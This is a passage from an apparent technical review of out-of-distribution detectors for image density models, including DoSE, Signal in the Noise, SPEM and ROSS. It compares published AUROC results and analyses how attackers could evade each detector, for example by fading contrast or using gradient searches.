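The sequence consists of prediction errors. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones, and the residual R_t is the error at position t divided by the usual size of such errors. For in-distribution images, residuals at different positions are uncorrelated if the predictions are right. Once the earlier values are known, the earlier residuals are fixed and the expected value of the next one is zero, so their product averages zero. In an unfamiliar image, the model fails to predict some of the structure, which leaves a pattern in the residuals. The test statistic is

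$$Q = d \sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

where d is the length of the sequence and $\hat\rho_l$ is the average product of residuals l places apart. A colour image 32 pixels wide has 96 values per row, so Wang and colleagues use only multiples of 96 for l, which compares each pixel with those directly below it. If the test uses the first ten such distances, Q averages about 12 for uncorrelated residuals, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. A correlation of only 0.1 at one distance adds 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 31, or more than five standard deviations.

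The simplest version fits a Gaussian to the pixels and uses linear predictions, with no neural network. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 95% on house numbers and 67% on faces. The likelihood under the same Gaussian had an AUROC of 2% on house numbers. Residuals from PixelCNN++, an autoregressive network, gave 83% on house numbers and 97% on faces.

Wang and colleagues take the linear version's success as a warning about the benchmarks, which seem to reward sensitivity to texture more than to content. They therefore also tested classes from CIFAR-100 that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10 but come from the same image collection. The AUROC was 60% for the linear version, 58% for PixelCNN++, and 80% to 84% for residuals from a variational autoencoder.

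The test measures only correlation, so a sequence of +1s and −1s chosen by coin tosses passes, even though it is unlike ordinary prediction errors. Contrast may be a more practical weakness. In the linear version, fading a picture towards the average training image by a factor k multiplies every residual by k. The published formula does not divide by the variance of the individual image, so each $\hat\rho_l$ shrinks by k² and Q by k⁴. At half contrast, a suspicious Q of 160 becomes 10, which is slightly below the average for uncorrelated residuals. Dividing by the image's own variance would remove this weakness.

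### Comparing means and covariances

The detector by Zhang and colleagues measures how far a group of latent vectors departs from a standard Gaussian. It computes their mean m and covariance S, and then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Gaussian q with that mean and covariance to the standard Gaussian p. In n dimensions, the constants in the two log-densities cancel and leave

$$\log q(z) - \log p(z) = \tfrac12\left(-\log|S| - (z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m) + z^\top z\right)$$

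The divergence is the average of this difference over vectors drawn from q. The middle product is a sum of n squared standard normal variables, so it averages n. The last product averages tr S + mᵀm, because the average square of each coordinate is its variance plus its squared mean. The result is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left(-\log|S| + \operatorname{tr} S + m^\top m - n\right)$$

For a single coordinate with mean zero and variance λ, this score is ½(λ − 1 − log λ), which is zero at λ = 1 and positive for any other variance. A shift in the mean also adds to the score, so it can't compensate for a narrow spread as it does in the typicality test. The contracted and shifted data have a variance of 0.25 and a mean of 0.866 in each coordinate. Their score is ½(1.386 + 0.25 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.693 per coordinate, or 532 in 768 dimensions, although their average log-density is exactly typical.

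A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has almost 300,000 different entries, far too many to estimate from a few images. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the shape of Glow's latent output, which has 48 channels of 4 × 4 positions. They split the output into 48 subvectors of 16 coordinates and treat these as 48 draws from one distribution. Splitting it the other way would give 16 subvectors of 48 coordinates. Because 16 points can't span 48 dimensions, the covariance determinant for a single image would be zero and the score infinite.

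Even the better split leaves little data for one image, because 48 subvectors have to determine 16 means and 136 variances and covariances. For perfectly Gaussian latent vectors, estimation error alone produces a score of about 1.8 for one image and 0.3 for a batch of five. The score also varies about five times less from batch to batch than from image to image. This helps explain why the method is weaker on single images, as the AUROCs for images with altered contrast show:

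| Glow trained on | Altered images | Contrast factor | One image | Batch of 5 | Batch of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.0 | not reported | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.3 | not reported | 84.3% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.3 | not reported | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 72.5% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | CelebA (faces) | 0.08 | 82.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
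| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 0.07 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

In batches of five, the typicality test scored between 28% and 51% on the same images. But fading still helps an attacker. It lowered the new detector's AUROC from 99.2% to 84.3% for faces under the CIFAR-10 model, from 90.0% to 72.0% for ImageNet32, and from 98.9% to 72.5% for single CIFAR-10 pictures under the house-number model. A contrast factor chosen against this detector's score, rather than against the likelihood, might lower the AUROC further.

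Mixing faces and house numbers in one batch no longer evades the detector, which reached an AUROC of 98.2% with batches of five. Rescaling latent vectors to the typical length made little difference, although the detector needed about five more images per batch when CIFAR-10 was involved. The detector did worse on images with similar content to the training data. Its AUROC for CIFAR-100 images under the CIFAR-10 model was only about 70% with 200 images per batch, and 54.1% for single images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the poor fit of their CIFAR-10 model, whose own samples don't look like meaningful pictures.

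A high score is strong evidence that the latent vectors aren't standard Gaussian, because the score is the smallest divergence that any distribution with their mean and covariance can have. A low score is much weaker evidence that they are. Latent vectors made of random +1s and −1s differ from standard Gaussian ones only in how their individual values are distributed. Their mean is near zero, their covariance is near the identity and their length is exactly the typical one, so this detector accepts them.

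### Testing for Gaussian noise

Signal in the Noise, the detector that did best on the brain recordings, can check those values. Bomatter and colleagues treat the thousands of coordinates in one latent vector as a sample, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This makes the test usable on single images.

The first of its two statistics, Anderson–Darling, sorts the coordinates and compares the share below each value with the share a normal distribution predicts, giving extra weight to the tails. It averages 1 for Gaussian noise and exceeds 3.9 about 1% of the time. For 768 random signs it is about 138. The second statistic uses a Fourier transform to measure how much of the vector's variation falls at each frequency, then divides the standard deviation of these amounts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for uncorrelated noise and rises when a repeating pattern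 concentrates the variation at a few frequencies.

The detector converts each statistic to its percentile among held-out ordinary images and uses the higher of the two percentiles. An operator can therefore set the false-alarm rate without any OOD examples. A poorly trained flow makes the test miss more outliers but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because the percentiles come from held-out images scored by the same flow.

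Bomatter and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 model on 19 kinds of image corruption. The combined test had an average AUROC of 85%, compared with 69% for typicality and 59% for the plain likelihood. On JPEG compression, the combined test reached 97% and typicality 44%. The two statistics in the combined test complement each other, since the comparison with a normal distribution responds more to brightness changes and the frequency measure responds more to motion blur.

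The test's weakest results were 60% on contrast corruption, where typicality reached 69%, and 64% on fog. An attacker who fades a picture may therefore have some success against it too. The test also raises false alarms on CIFAR-10 pictures with large plain backgrounds, because the network leaves visible flat patches in their latent vectors.

No finite set of tests covers all forms of dependence. Suppose the first 384 coordinates of a latent vector are Gaussian noise and the other 384 repeat them with randomly chosen signs. Each coordinate follows a normal distribution, and the random signs remove the correlation between the halves. The Anderson–Darling statistic averages about 1.3, well below 3.9, and the frequency ratio stays near 1. Yet every magnitude occurs twice, which practically never happens in genuine noise. Correlating the squared coordinates would expose this pattern but could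 miss others. The example proves a gap in the test, but nobody has shown that such a vector decodes to an image an attacker would want.

### Checking the parts of the likelihood

If an input's latent density is 60 above average and its volume term is 60 below, its log-likelihood is exactly typical. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) proposed DoSE to catch such cases.

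DoSE uses the training data to build smoothed histograms of the log-likelihood and each of its two parts. It scores a new input by summing the three log-frequencies, so an unusually high or low value lowers the score. Morningstar and colleagues had hoped to use a theoretical bound to choose the best statistic, but several candidates did equally well by that measure, so the researchers combined them. A second version replaces the separate histograms with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training values and can reject combinations of individually ordinary values.

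The benefit is clearest for a Glow model trained on faces, where the typicality test had an AUROC of 63.4% on single CIFAR-10 images. DoSE reached 86.1% with histograms and 94.9% with the support vector machine. Faces and CIFAR-10 images are largely separate on a plot of latent density against volume term, even though the sums of the two terms overlap.

DoSE did much worse when Bomatter and colleagues applied it to a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on faces was 43.2%, compared with 97.6% in the original paper. Much of this gap must come from the models or the images, because the plain likelihood's AUROC also fell, from 91.4% in the original experiments to 49.6% in the later ones. Resizing the images can have a large effect, since Bomatter and colleagues recount that a diffusion-based detector scored 99.9% on the same pair of datasets when the smaller images were enlarged, which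 blurs them, and 50.2% when the larger ones were shrunk.

The original results have gaps too. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, DoSE was close to chance on CIFAR-100, at about 57%, and on upside-down CIFAR-10 images, at 52% to 53%. It was also at chance on mirrored images, but accepting those is reasonable. The log-likelihood follows from the other two statistics DoSE uses, so an attacker has to match only two independent numbers.

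### Ratios, compression and the price of correction

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues should cancel whatever the main model and the background model have both learned, such as how backgrounds look. However, the ratio doesn't measure how unlikely an input is under both models. If a change lowers both log-densities by 500, the ratio stays the same.

Morningstar and colleagues tried this method with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC was within 0.1 percentage points of the plain likelihood's on every dataset. On house numbers the AUROC was 6.4%, so the background model apparently corrected nothing. With Glow trained on house numbers, the ratio lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 99.0% to 81.9%. They caution that they may have used the method outside its intended setting, because Glow may not separate background from content as an autoregressive model can.

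Serrà and colleagues use a compression program in place of a background model. A program that stores an image in b bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᵇ. If c is b divided by the number of values in the image, and the NLL is also in bits per dimension, the score is

$$S(x) = \mathrm{NLL}(x) - c(x)$$

A high score means that a general-purpose compressor describes the image better than the trained model does. The price of this correction appears on pairs of datasets where the likelihood already worked. Bomatter and colleagues compared the methods on single images, using PNG as the compressor:

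| Flow trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Compression-corrected | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 78.2% | 80.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 61.5% | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 72.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 22.4% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 7.7% | 77.6% | 98.6% |

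Subtracting an image's compressed size from its NLL fixes the CIFAR-10 model's failure to detect house numbers, but loses 25 points when the model is trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture has a high NLL under the house-number model partly because it is complex, and the subtraction removes that part of the evidence.

The figures for the face model need caution because other researchers got very different results. On house numbers, the correction had an AUROC of 7.7% here, 83.9% when Zhang and colleagues used Glow and another compressor, and 100% when Wang and colleagues used PixelCNN++. The method's performance evidently depends heavily on the model, the compressor and how the images are prepared. The method also assumes that outliers are simpler than ordinary images. When Wang and colleagues built synthetic outliers that were slightly more complex, the correction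 completely failed to separate them from ordinary images with an autoregressive model.

An attacker could look for changes that add more to the compressed size than to the NLL, such as a texture that the flow predicts well but PNG stores inefficiently. Compressed size has no useful gradient, so the attacker would have to search by trial and error or use a smooth substitute for the compressor.

### Reconstructing the input

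Reconstruction error measures something the likelihood does not. Osada and colleagues also penalize atypical latent length, but an image still passes if it reconstructs accurately and its latent length is typical. The score also depends on the precision of the computer's arithmetic, because an exact inverse would leave no error.

A diffusion model allows a richer comparison because it can add noise to an image and estimate the clean original at many noise levels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) uses this process in a method called DISC. At each level, four measures compare the noisy image with its denoised version: pixel error, similarity of local structure, similarity in the features of another network, and the stability of the diffusion model's internal signals. Further measures compare textures and spatial frequencies.

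To detect OOD images using the resulting long list of numbers for each image, Jaziri and colleagues fit an isolation forest to the lists from ordinary images. This method splits the data at random and treats points as anomalies if it takes few splits to isolate them. For each training set, they averaged the AUROC over five kinds of OOD data. Trained on ImageNet, DISC reached 74.0%, compared with 65.3% for the best classifier-based detector. Trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 82.6%, slightly below the 84.2% of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses a classifier's internal features. On tabular data it averaged 86%, two points above the same approach with pixel-style error alone.

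DISC's larger advantage is in identifying the type of change. With ImageNet, a small network trained on the lists identified the type of OOD data in 62.0% of cases, compared with 33.7% when it used the combined scores of the ten classifier-based detectors. With CIFAR-10 the figures were 71.3% and 70.8%, so most of the benefit there seems to come from having several numbers rather than from the diffusion model. Obtaining the extra information takes more computation, because the model has to denoise each input at several levels.

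### What a finite list leaves open

Jaziri and colleagues support their use of many statistics with a theorem about single statistics, which extends a result by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. Let P be the distribution of ordinary data, and let φ be any statistic that gives different inputs the same value on a nonzero share of the data. Then there are two other distinct distributions under which φ has the same distribution as under P. A test that uses only φ flags samples from all three at the same rate, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

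The proof divides the inputs that share a value of φ into two groups, both of which occur under P. One new distribution makes the first group more common and the other makes the second more common, but neither changes how often each value of φ occurs. If P is a two-dimensional Gaussian and φ is its density, the groups could be the left and right halves of each circle around the origin. One new distribution would then put more probability on the left and the other on the right, but the density scores would have the same distribution under both as under P.

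The theorem is about populations, and each sample in that example is a point that P could have produced, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that inputs with strange content will pass. φ also doesn't have to be a single number. If different images share the same 600 statistics, the same construction defeats any test that uses only those statistics.

Most lists of smooth statistics still leave other images that match on every statistic. Matching k statistics on an image with d values means solving k equations in d unknowns. If the statistics' gradients are linearly independent at an image, the solutions near it form a surface with d − k dimensions. For a colour image with 3,072 values, the two independent numbers in DoSE leave 3,070 dimensions, and six statistics at each of 100 noise levels would leave 2,472. Even more than 3,072 statistics wouldn't close the gap completely, because detectors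 accept ranges of values. If the statistics are continuous, all images close enough to one well inside those ranges are also accepted.

The number of dimensions is a poor guide to how hard evasion is, because the attacker also has to preserve the picture. Suppose each of two statistics rises by 1 when the input moves a distance of 1 along that statistic's gradient. If the gradients are at right angles, raising one statistic by 1 without changing the other takes a step of length 1. If the gradients are only 10 degrees apart, it takes a step of length 5.8, because moving along either gradient raises both statistics almost equally. Additional statistics can therefore make the necessary change too large to hide. Statistics that nearly always move together can be especially useful if they stop doing so in an outlier.

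Accidental and deliberate changes also differ. If an accidental change has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of four unrelated tests, only one in 10,000 passes them all. An attacker with access to the gradients can instead search for an input that satisfies all four at once:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\varphi_j(x') - t_j\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert x'_i - x_i \rvert \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

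Here $t_j$ is an ordinary value of statistic j. Each new defence adds one term to the sum. The search may still fail if no image within the limit satisfies every condition, and the only way to find out is to try.

### Were the defences attacked?

Published experiments rarely test whether additional statistics close the gaps. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but their contrast changes and latent rescaling were designed to defeat likelihood and latent-length tests. They mention that an attacker could sample latent vectors from any distribution and decode them into images. They argue that this would not necessarily defeat their detector, but report no experiment testing it.

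The main tests of the white-noise detector, DoSE and Signal in the Noise use other datasets, synthetic images, flipped pictures or standard corruptions. The CIFAR-10 tests of DISC include adversarial images made with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, but that attack targets a classifier, as do the attacks that Osada and colleagues used. No attacker in these experiments adjusts the input to lower the defence's own score.

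An attack that includes the detector's score would be straightforward to set up against several of these detectors, because the white-noise statistic, the divergence formula, the DoSE histograms and both parts of Signal in the Noise have usable gradients almost everywhere. This kind of attack was enough to defeat the PixelCNN density check that Uesato and colleagues tested.

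## Does it help to measure density in learned features or to perturb the input first?

A designer can change what the density model receives, either by replacing the pixels with features from a pretrained network or by adding noise to the image before scoring it. In published tests, features from a good network correct the reversed ranking on house numbers, but the detector then misses differences that the network's features don't capture. Adding noise can also correct the ranking, but the strongest evidence that it protects against attackers comes from detectors that use classifier scores rather than densities.

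### Fitting the density to features

An encoder is a network that turns an image x into a list of numbers, its feature vector g(x). In an image classifier, the layers before the last form an encoder, and the last layer predicts the class from the features they compute. A feature-based detector fits a density model $p_G$ to the features of ordinary images and gives a new image x the score $\log p_G(g(x))$.

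In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that pixel space is poorly suited to measuring density because images cluster there by colour, brightness and texture. Moving an object a few pixels sideways can also put the new image far from the original in that space. A good encoder places images with similar content close together.

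They trained a small diffusion model on the features of ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and computed log-densities by solving the differential equation. The OOD images came from four other collections, including textures and photographs of plants and animals. They compared the density with two simpler scores that also need no labels. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to nearby training features, and the residual score measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. The table gives the average AUROC over the four collections:

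| Encoder | Density | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, trained without labels | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| DINO, trained without labels | 87.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 93.2% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| ViT, trained with labels | 95.2% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| ResNet50d, trained with labels | 83.2% | 89.7% | 86.7% |

The choice of encoder affects detection much more than the choice of score. Switching from MAE to DINOv2 raised the density's AUROC by 29 points, while the three scores differed by at most 3 points on the same label-free encoder. With MAE, the density's AUROC on the plant and animal photographs was 41.4%, below the 50% expected by chance, so a reversal can occur in feature space too. The density did worse than both simpler scores on all three convolutional encoders, which include ResNet50d. Ding and colleagues suggest that these encoders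 need a bigger density model because their feature vectors are larger.

With DINOv2, diffusion models that fitted ordinary features better also detected outliers better, but in experiments by Li and colleagues, a better fit sometimes made detection worse, including in a classifier's features. Comparing these results with those of pixel models isn't quite fair either. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and ViT from ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset related to ImageNet-1K, so the encoders may already have learned to recognise the kinds of things in the OOD images.

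Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a similar test on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. They used the features of ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, and compared two densities with six established detectors. One was the full log-density of the features. The other was only the density of the point the features reach at the noise end of the diffusion model, which follows a Gaussian and so depends only on that point's length. In the table of AUROCs, "near" outliers look similar to the training images but show other things, and "far" outliers include digits and textures:

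| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log-density | 87.3% | 91.7% | 76.2% | 79.4% | 52.2% | 63.8% |
| Density at the noise end | 89.4% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| Simple Gaussian density | 69.2% | 75.4% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Best established detector | 90.6% | 93.5% | 81.1% | 82.9% | 83.7% | 93.9% |

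On house numbers, the full log-density under the CIFAR-10 model reached 93.3%, where flows on pixels had scored between 5% and 11%. Density scores can therefore avoid the reversal. Järve and colleagues conclude that feature densities are comparable to the leading detectors, but this holds only for the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion density was close to chance for near outliers and did worse than a Gaussian that takes under a minute to fit. They suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

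Neither study tested altered inputs, such as pictures with adjusted contrast, or attacked its detector.

### When low density is the best possible score

Järve and colleagues also prove that ranking inputs by low density is optimal if the outliers are spread uniformly. Let p be the density of ordinary data and q the density of outliers. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, states that at any false-alarm rate, no test catches more outliers than one that flags inputs for which the ratio

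$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

is above a threshold. If q is a constant c wherever ordinary data can occur, then r(x) = c/p(x). Sorting inputs from lowest to highest density puts them in exactly the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest ratio. The density score therefore has the best possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate, and so the best possible AUROC.

The same argument works for non-uniform outliers if the ratio depends only on p(x) and falls as p(x) rises. If ordinary data follow a standard Gaussian, outliers from a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2 meet this condition. If the outliers' standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the ratio is highest at the centre, where p(x) is also highest, so ranking inputs by low density puts them in the worst possible order.

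The uniformity assumption is a strong one. In pixel space, a uniformly random image looks like coloured static, not a house number. In feature space, suppose the 512 features of ResNet-18 follow a standard Gaussian and outliers are uniform between −5 and 5 in every feature. The squared length is then about 512 for ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 32, and about 4,267 for outliers. Almost any detector could separate the two, so optimality in this case is little evidence of how well a detector handles harder ones.

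Uniformity also depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues hypothesise that some transformation of the space can always make the outliers uniform, but they leave the question to future work. If the outlier density q is known and positive throughout a convex region, the Knothe–Rosenblatt construction provides such a transformation, and ranking points by the inlier density in the new coordinates is the same as ranking them by p(x)/q(x). The designer still has to guess the outlier distribution, and an encoder trained for another purpose is unlikely to make the outliers uniform.

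### Blind spots inherited from the encoder

If two images have the same feature vector, every score computed from the features is the same for both, so a better density model or more feature statistics can't distinguish them. ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, so there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a very small change to the image leaves the features unchanged.

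Suppose a camera on a production line photographs metal bars as rows of six pixels. The encoder computes two features, the average brightness and the average difference between neighbouring pixels, ignoring the sign:

| Picture | Pixels | Average brightness | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 0, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Bar shifted by one pixel | 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Bar broken in two | 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 | 3 | 3.6 |

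The shifted bar is as good as the original, so it should get the same score. A pixel-based detector might flag it if every bar in the training data lay in the original position. The broken bar also gets the same score, even though it is the defect the camera is there to find. The encoder ignores where bright pixels are, so the detector doesn't flag the shift, but it also misses the break.

Real encoders are rarely this strict, but Ding and colleagues found a similar effect in tissue images, with healthy tissue as the ordinary data and tumours as outliers. The density score had an AUROC of 89.4% with Uni, an encoder trained on microscope images of tissue, but 61.3% with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. The nearest-neighbour and residual scores did no better with DINO. DINO's features apparently contain little that these scores can use to distinguish tumours from healthy tissue.

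Kim and Yoon give further evidence from altered handwritten digits. They scored each digit by how similar its features were to those of the training digits, using ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet. This score detected fog with an AUROC of 99.97%, but its AUROC was only 70.7% for shifted digits, 69.8% for slanted ones and 62.0% for rotated ones. Whether this is a failure depends on the application, since shifting a 6 leaves it a 6 but turning it upside down makes it a 9. Some of the altered digits may also look like ordinary handwriting.

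An attacker who has the encoder doesn't need a perfect match. The chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x \log p_G(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla \log p_G(g(x))$$

where $J_g(x)$ contains the derivatives of the features. The attacker can use this gradient in the same search as before, or move the features of a house number towards those of a particular horse. The second method doesn't even require the density model. Small pixel changes can easily alter a classifier's features, so there is little reason to expect feature densities to resist such attacks, but only an experiment could show how well they do.

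### Adding more noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon keep the density model on pixels but add noise before scoring. Their earlier experiment added noise only to house numbers, which isn't possible in practice because a detector doesn't know in advance which images are outliers. Their method, SPEM, therefore uses similarity to the training data to set the amount of noise:

1. Compute the ResNet-152 features of all training images and store them, after capping unusually large values.
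2. For a new image, compute λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored vector. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to every pixel value, where α is 0.4 and pixel values run from 0 to 1.
4. Score the noisy image with the flow and flag it if the likelihood is low.

With a similarity of 0.95, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 of the 256 brightness levels. With a similarity of 0.75, it is 0.1, or about 26 levels.

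The theory starts from the entropy decomposition of the gap between average scores. If only the outliers receive noise, with standard deviation σ, their distribution changes from Q to Q′. A theorem called the entropy power inequality gives a minimum for the entropy of Q′, and the divergence of Q′ from the model can't be negative. Replacing the entropy by its minimum and the divergence by zero gives

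$$\text{gap} \ge \frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The right-hand side rises with σ, so enough noise guarantees that ordinary data score higher on average.

In the earlier example, ordinary data follow a standard Gaussian, outliers have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model is perfect. The bound is then ½ log(0.25 + σ²) per coordinate, and the true gap is ½(σ² − 0.75). Both are positive once σ exceeds 0.866. At σ = 1, the bound is 0.112 and the true gap is 0.125.

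A second bound covers noise on both kinds of data. If the noise has a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ on outliers and $\sigma_P$ on ordinary data, the bound in the Gaussian example simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{d} \ge \frac12 \log\left(0.25 + \sigma_Q^2\right) - \frac12 \sigma_P^2$$

so noise on ordinary data makes the guarantee weaker. The general version allows the amount of noise to vary at random, but only independently of the image, whereas SPEM computes it from the image. Both bounds also concern average scores and guarantee nothing about a single input, including one that an attacker has chosen.

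Kim and Yoon tested SPEM on ten pairs of datasets with ResFlow, another normalizing flow. They also tested a variant that discards the image and scores only the noise, and a detector that uses only the similarity λ. The AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Tested against | Plain likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
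| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 2.8% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 88.0% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
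| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

SPEM corrects the reversal, but similarity alone does at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM beats similarity, and present the results as evidence that entropy drives the likelihood. The noise-only results support that view, but also suggest that on these datasets the density model mostly converts the similarity into another number. Low similarity leads to strong noise, and the flow gives strong noise a low likelihood.

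### If the attacker controls the similarity

An attacker can undo the correction in SPEM by raising the similarity. ResNet-152 is publicly available, so the attacker can compute gradients and adjust a house number until its features point in nearly the same direction as those of some CIFAR-10 picture. Because SPEM uses the highest similarity to any stored image, one match is enough. As λ approaches 1, the noise disappears and the score returns to the plain likelihood, which had an AUROC of 2.6% on house numbers, so the detector would accept almost all of them. In the noise-only variant, the image affects the score only through the similarity, so raising it would defeat that variant on any pair of datasets.

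For a flow trained on house numbers, an attacker would have to raise both the similarity and the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 picture, because the plain likelihood is already enough to detect such pictures. The attacker could raise the likelihood by reducing the contrast, for example, but would have to check that this didn't change the features too much.

A two-sided test might not stop the attack either, because the attacker could aim for the similarity at which the added noise gives the house number an ordinary average score.

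Kim and Yoon tested an unreliable similarity signal, though not an attack. They drew λ at random instead of measuring it, with means of 0.65 for ordinary images and 0.60 for outliers. This signal alone had an AUROC of about 76%. SPEM, with α reduced to 0.1, reached between 78% and 82% for a flow trained on house numbers, which Kim and Yoon take as evidence that the flow adds information. But the plain likelihood of ResFlow had AUROCs of 99.5% to 99.9% on the same pairs. Adding noise controlled by an unreliable signal can therefore make a good detector much worse.

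### Smoothing a classifier's score

Another defence scores many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses this idea to protect scores based on a classifier's outputs or features. A high score means that the input looks ordinary. The paper's method, ROSS, makes 25 copies by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then computes the median score M and the median distance D of the scores from M. D measures how unstable the score is.

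ROSS rewards stability only if the median is above a threshold T that 95% of ordinary images exceed. For such images the final score is

$$S = T + (M - T)\left(1 + \frac{w}{D}\right)$$

with w = 0.05. Below the threshold, S is just M. If T = 2 and M = 3, an image with D = 0.05 scores 4.0 and one with D = 0.5 scores 3.1. The threshold prevents ROSS from rewarding outliers with low but very stable scores. Stability is unreliable by itself, with an average AUROC of 70.5% for CIFAR-10 but only 34.4% for CIFAR-100.

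Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS against PGD attacks with full access to the classifier. Some of the attacks aimed at evasion and others at false alarms. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value:

| Classifier score | Evasion, unsmoothed | Evasion, ROSS | False alarms, unsmoothed | False alarms, ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
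| Highest class probability | 3.8% | 52.7% | 27.9% | 52.3% |
| Energy (combines all class outputs) | 3.2% | 51.2% | 20.8% | 57.0% |
| GEN (entropy of the prediction) | 3.5% | 54.3% | 26.0% | 56.9% |
| fDBD (distance from class boundaries) | 17.9% | 58.8% | 35.5% | 59.1% |

ROSS greatly improves these scores but leaves them only slightly better than chance. fDBD with ROSS had an AUROC of 81.0% against both attacks with changes of up to 2 levels. On CIFAR-100, 8-level attacks pushed every score below 50% even with ROSS.

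The noise also worsens detection without an attack. For GEN, noise of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered images but 18.9% under the 8-level evasion attack. The chosen level of 0.1 gave 84.7% and 54.3%, while 0.25 gave 58.8% and 50.5%. Stoica and colleagues describe the loss at 0.1 as minimal, but 6.4 points is substantial.

The main attacks target the unsmoothed score, so they could understate how vulnerable ROSS is. Stoica and colleagues checked this by attacking ROSS itself, using gradients averaged over random noise. This attack was weaker than the standard one, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. The result is useful evidence against such an understatement, but it covers only one setting, with changes of up to 4 levels and five noisy copies.

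These results don't show that smoothing protects a density. For a Gaussian density with covariance matrix K, adding noise with standard deviation s changes the average score to

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x + \text{noise})] = \log p(x) - \frac{s^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(K^{-1})$$

The last term is the same for every image. In the 768-dimensional standard Gaussian, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers every average by 3.84. An attack that raises the log-density by 100 also raises the smoothed score by 100, so averaging gives no protection. A deep flow has a more irregular density, and smoothing might remove some of the irregularities an attacker exploits. But noise of 0.1 is ten times the level that pushed house numbers below CIFAR-10 pictures in Kim and Yoon's first experiment, so it could dominate the score.

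### Consistency across transformations

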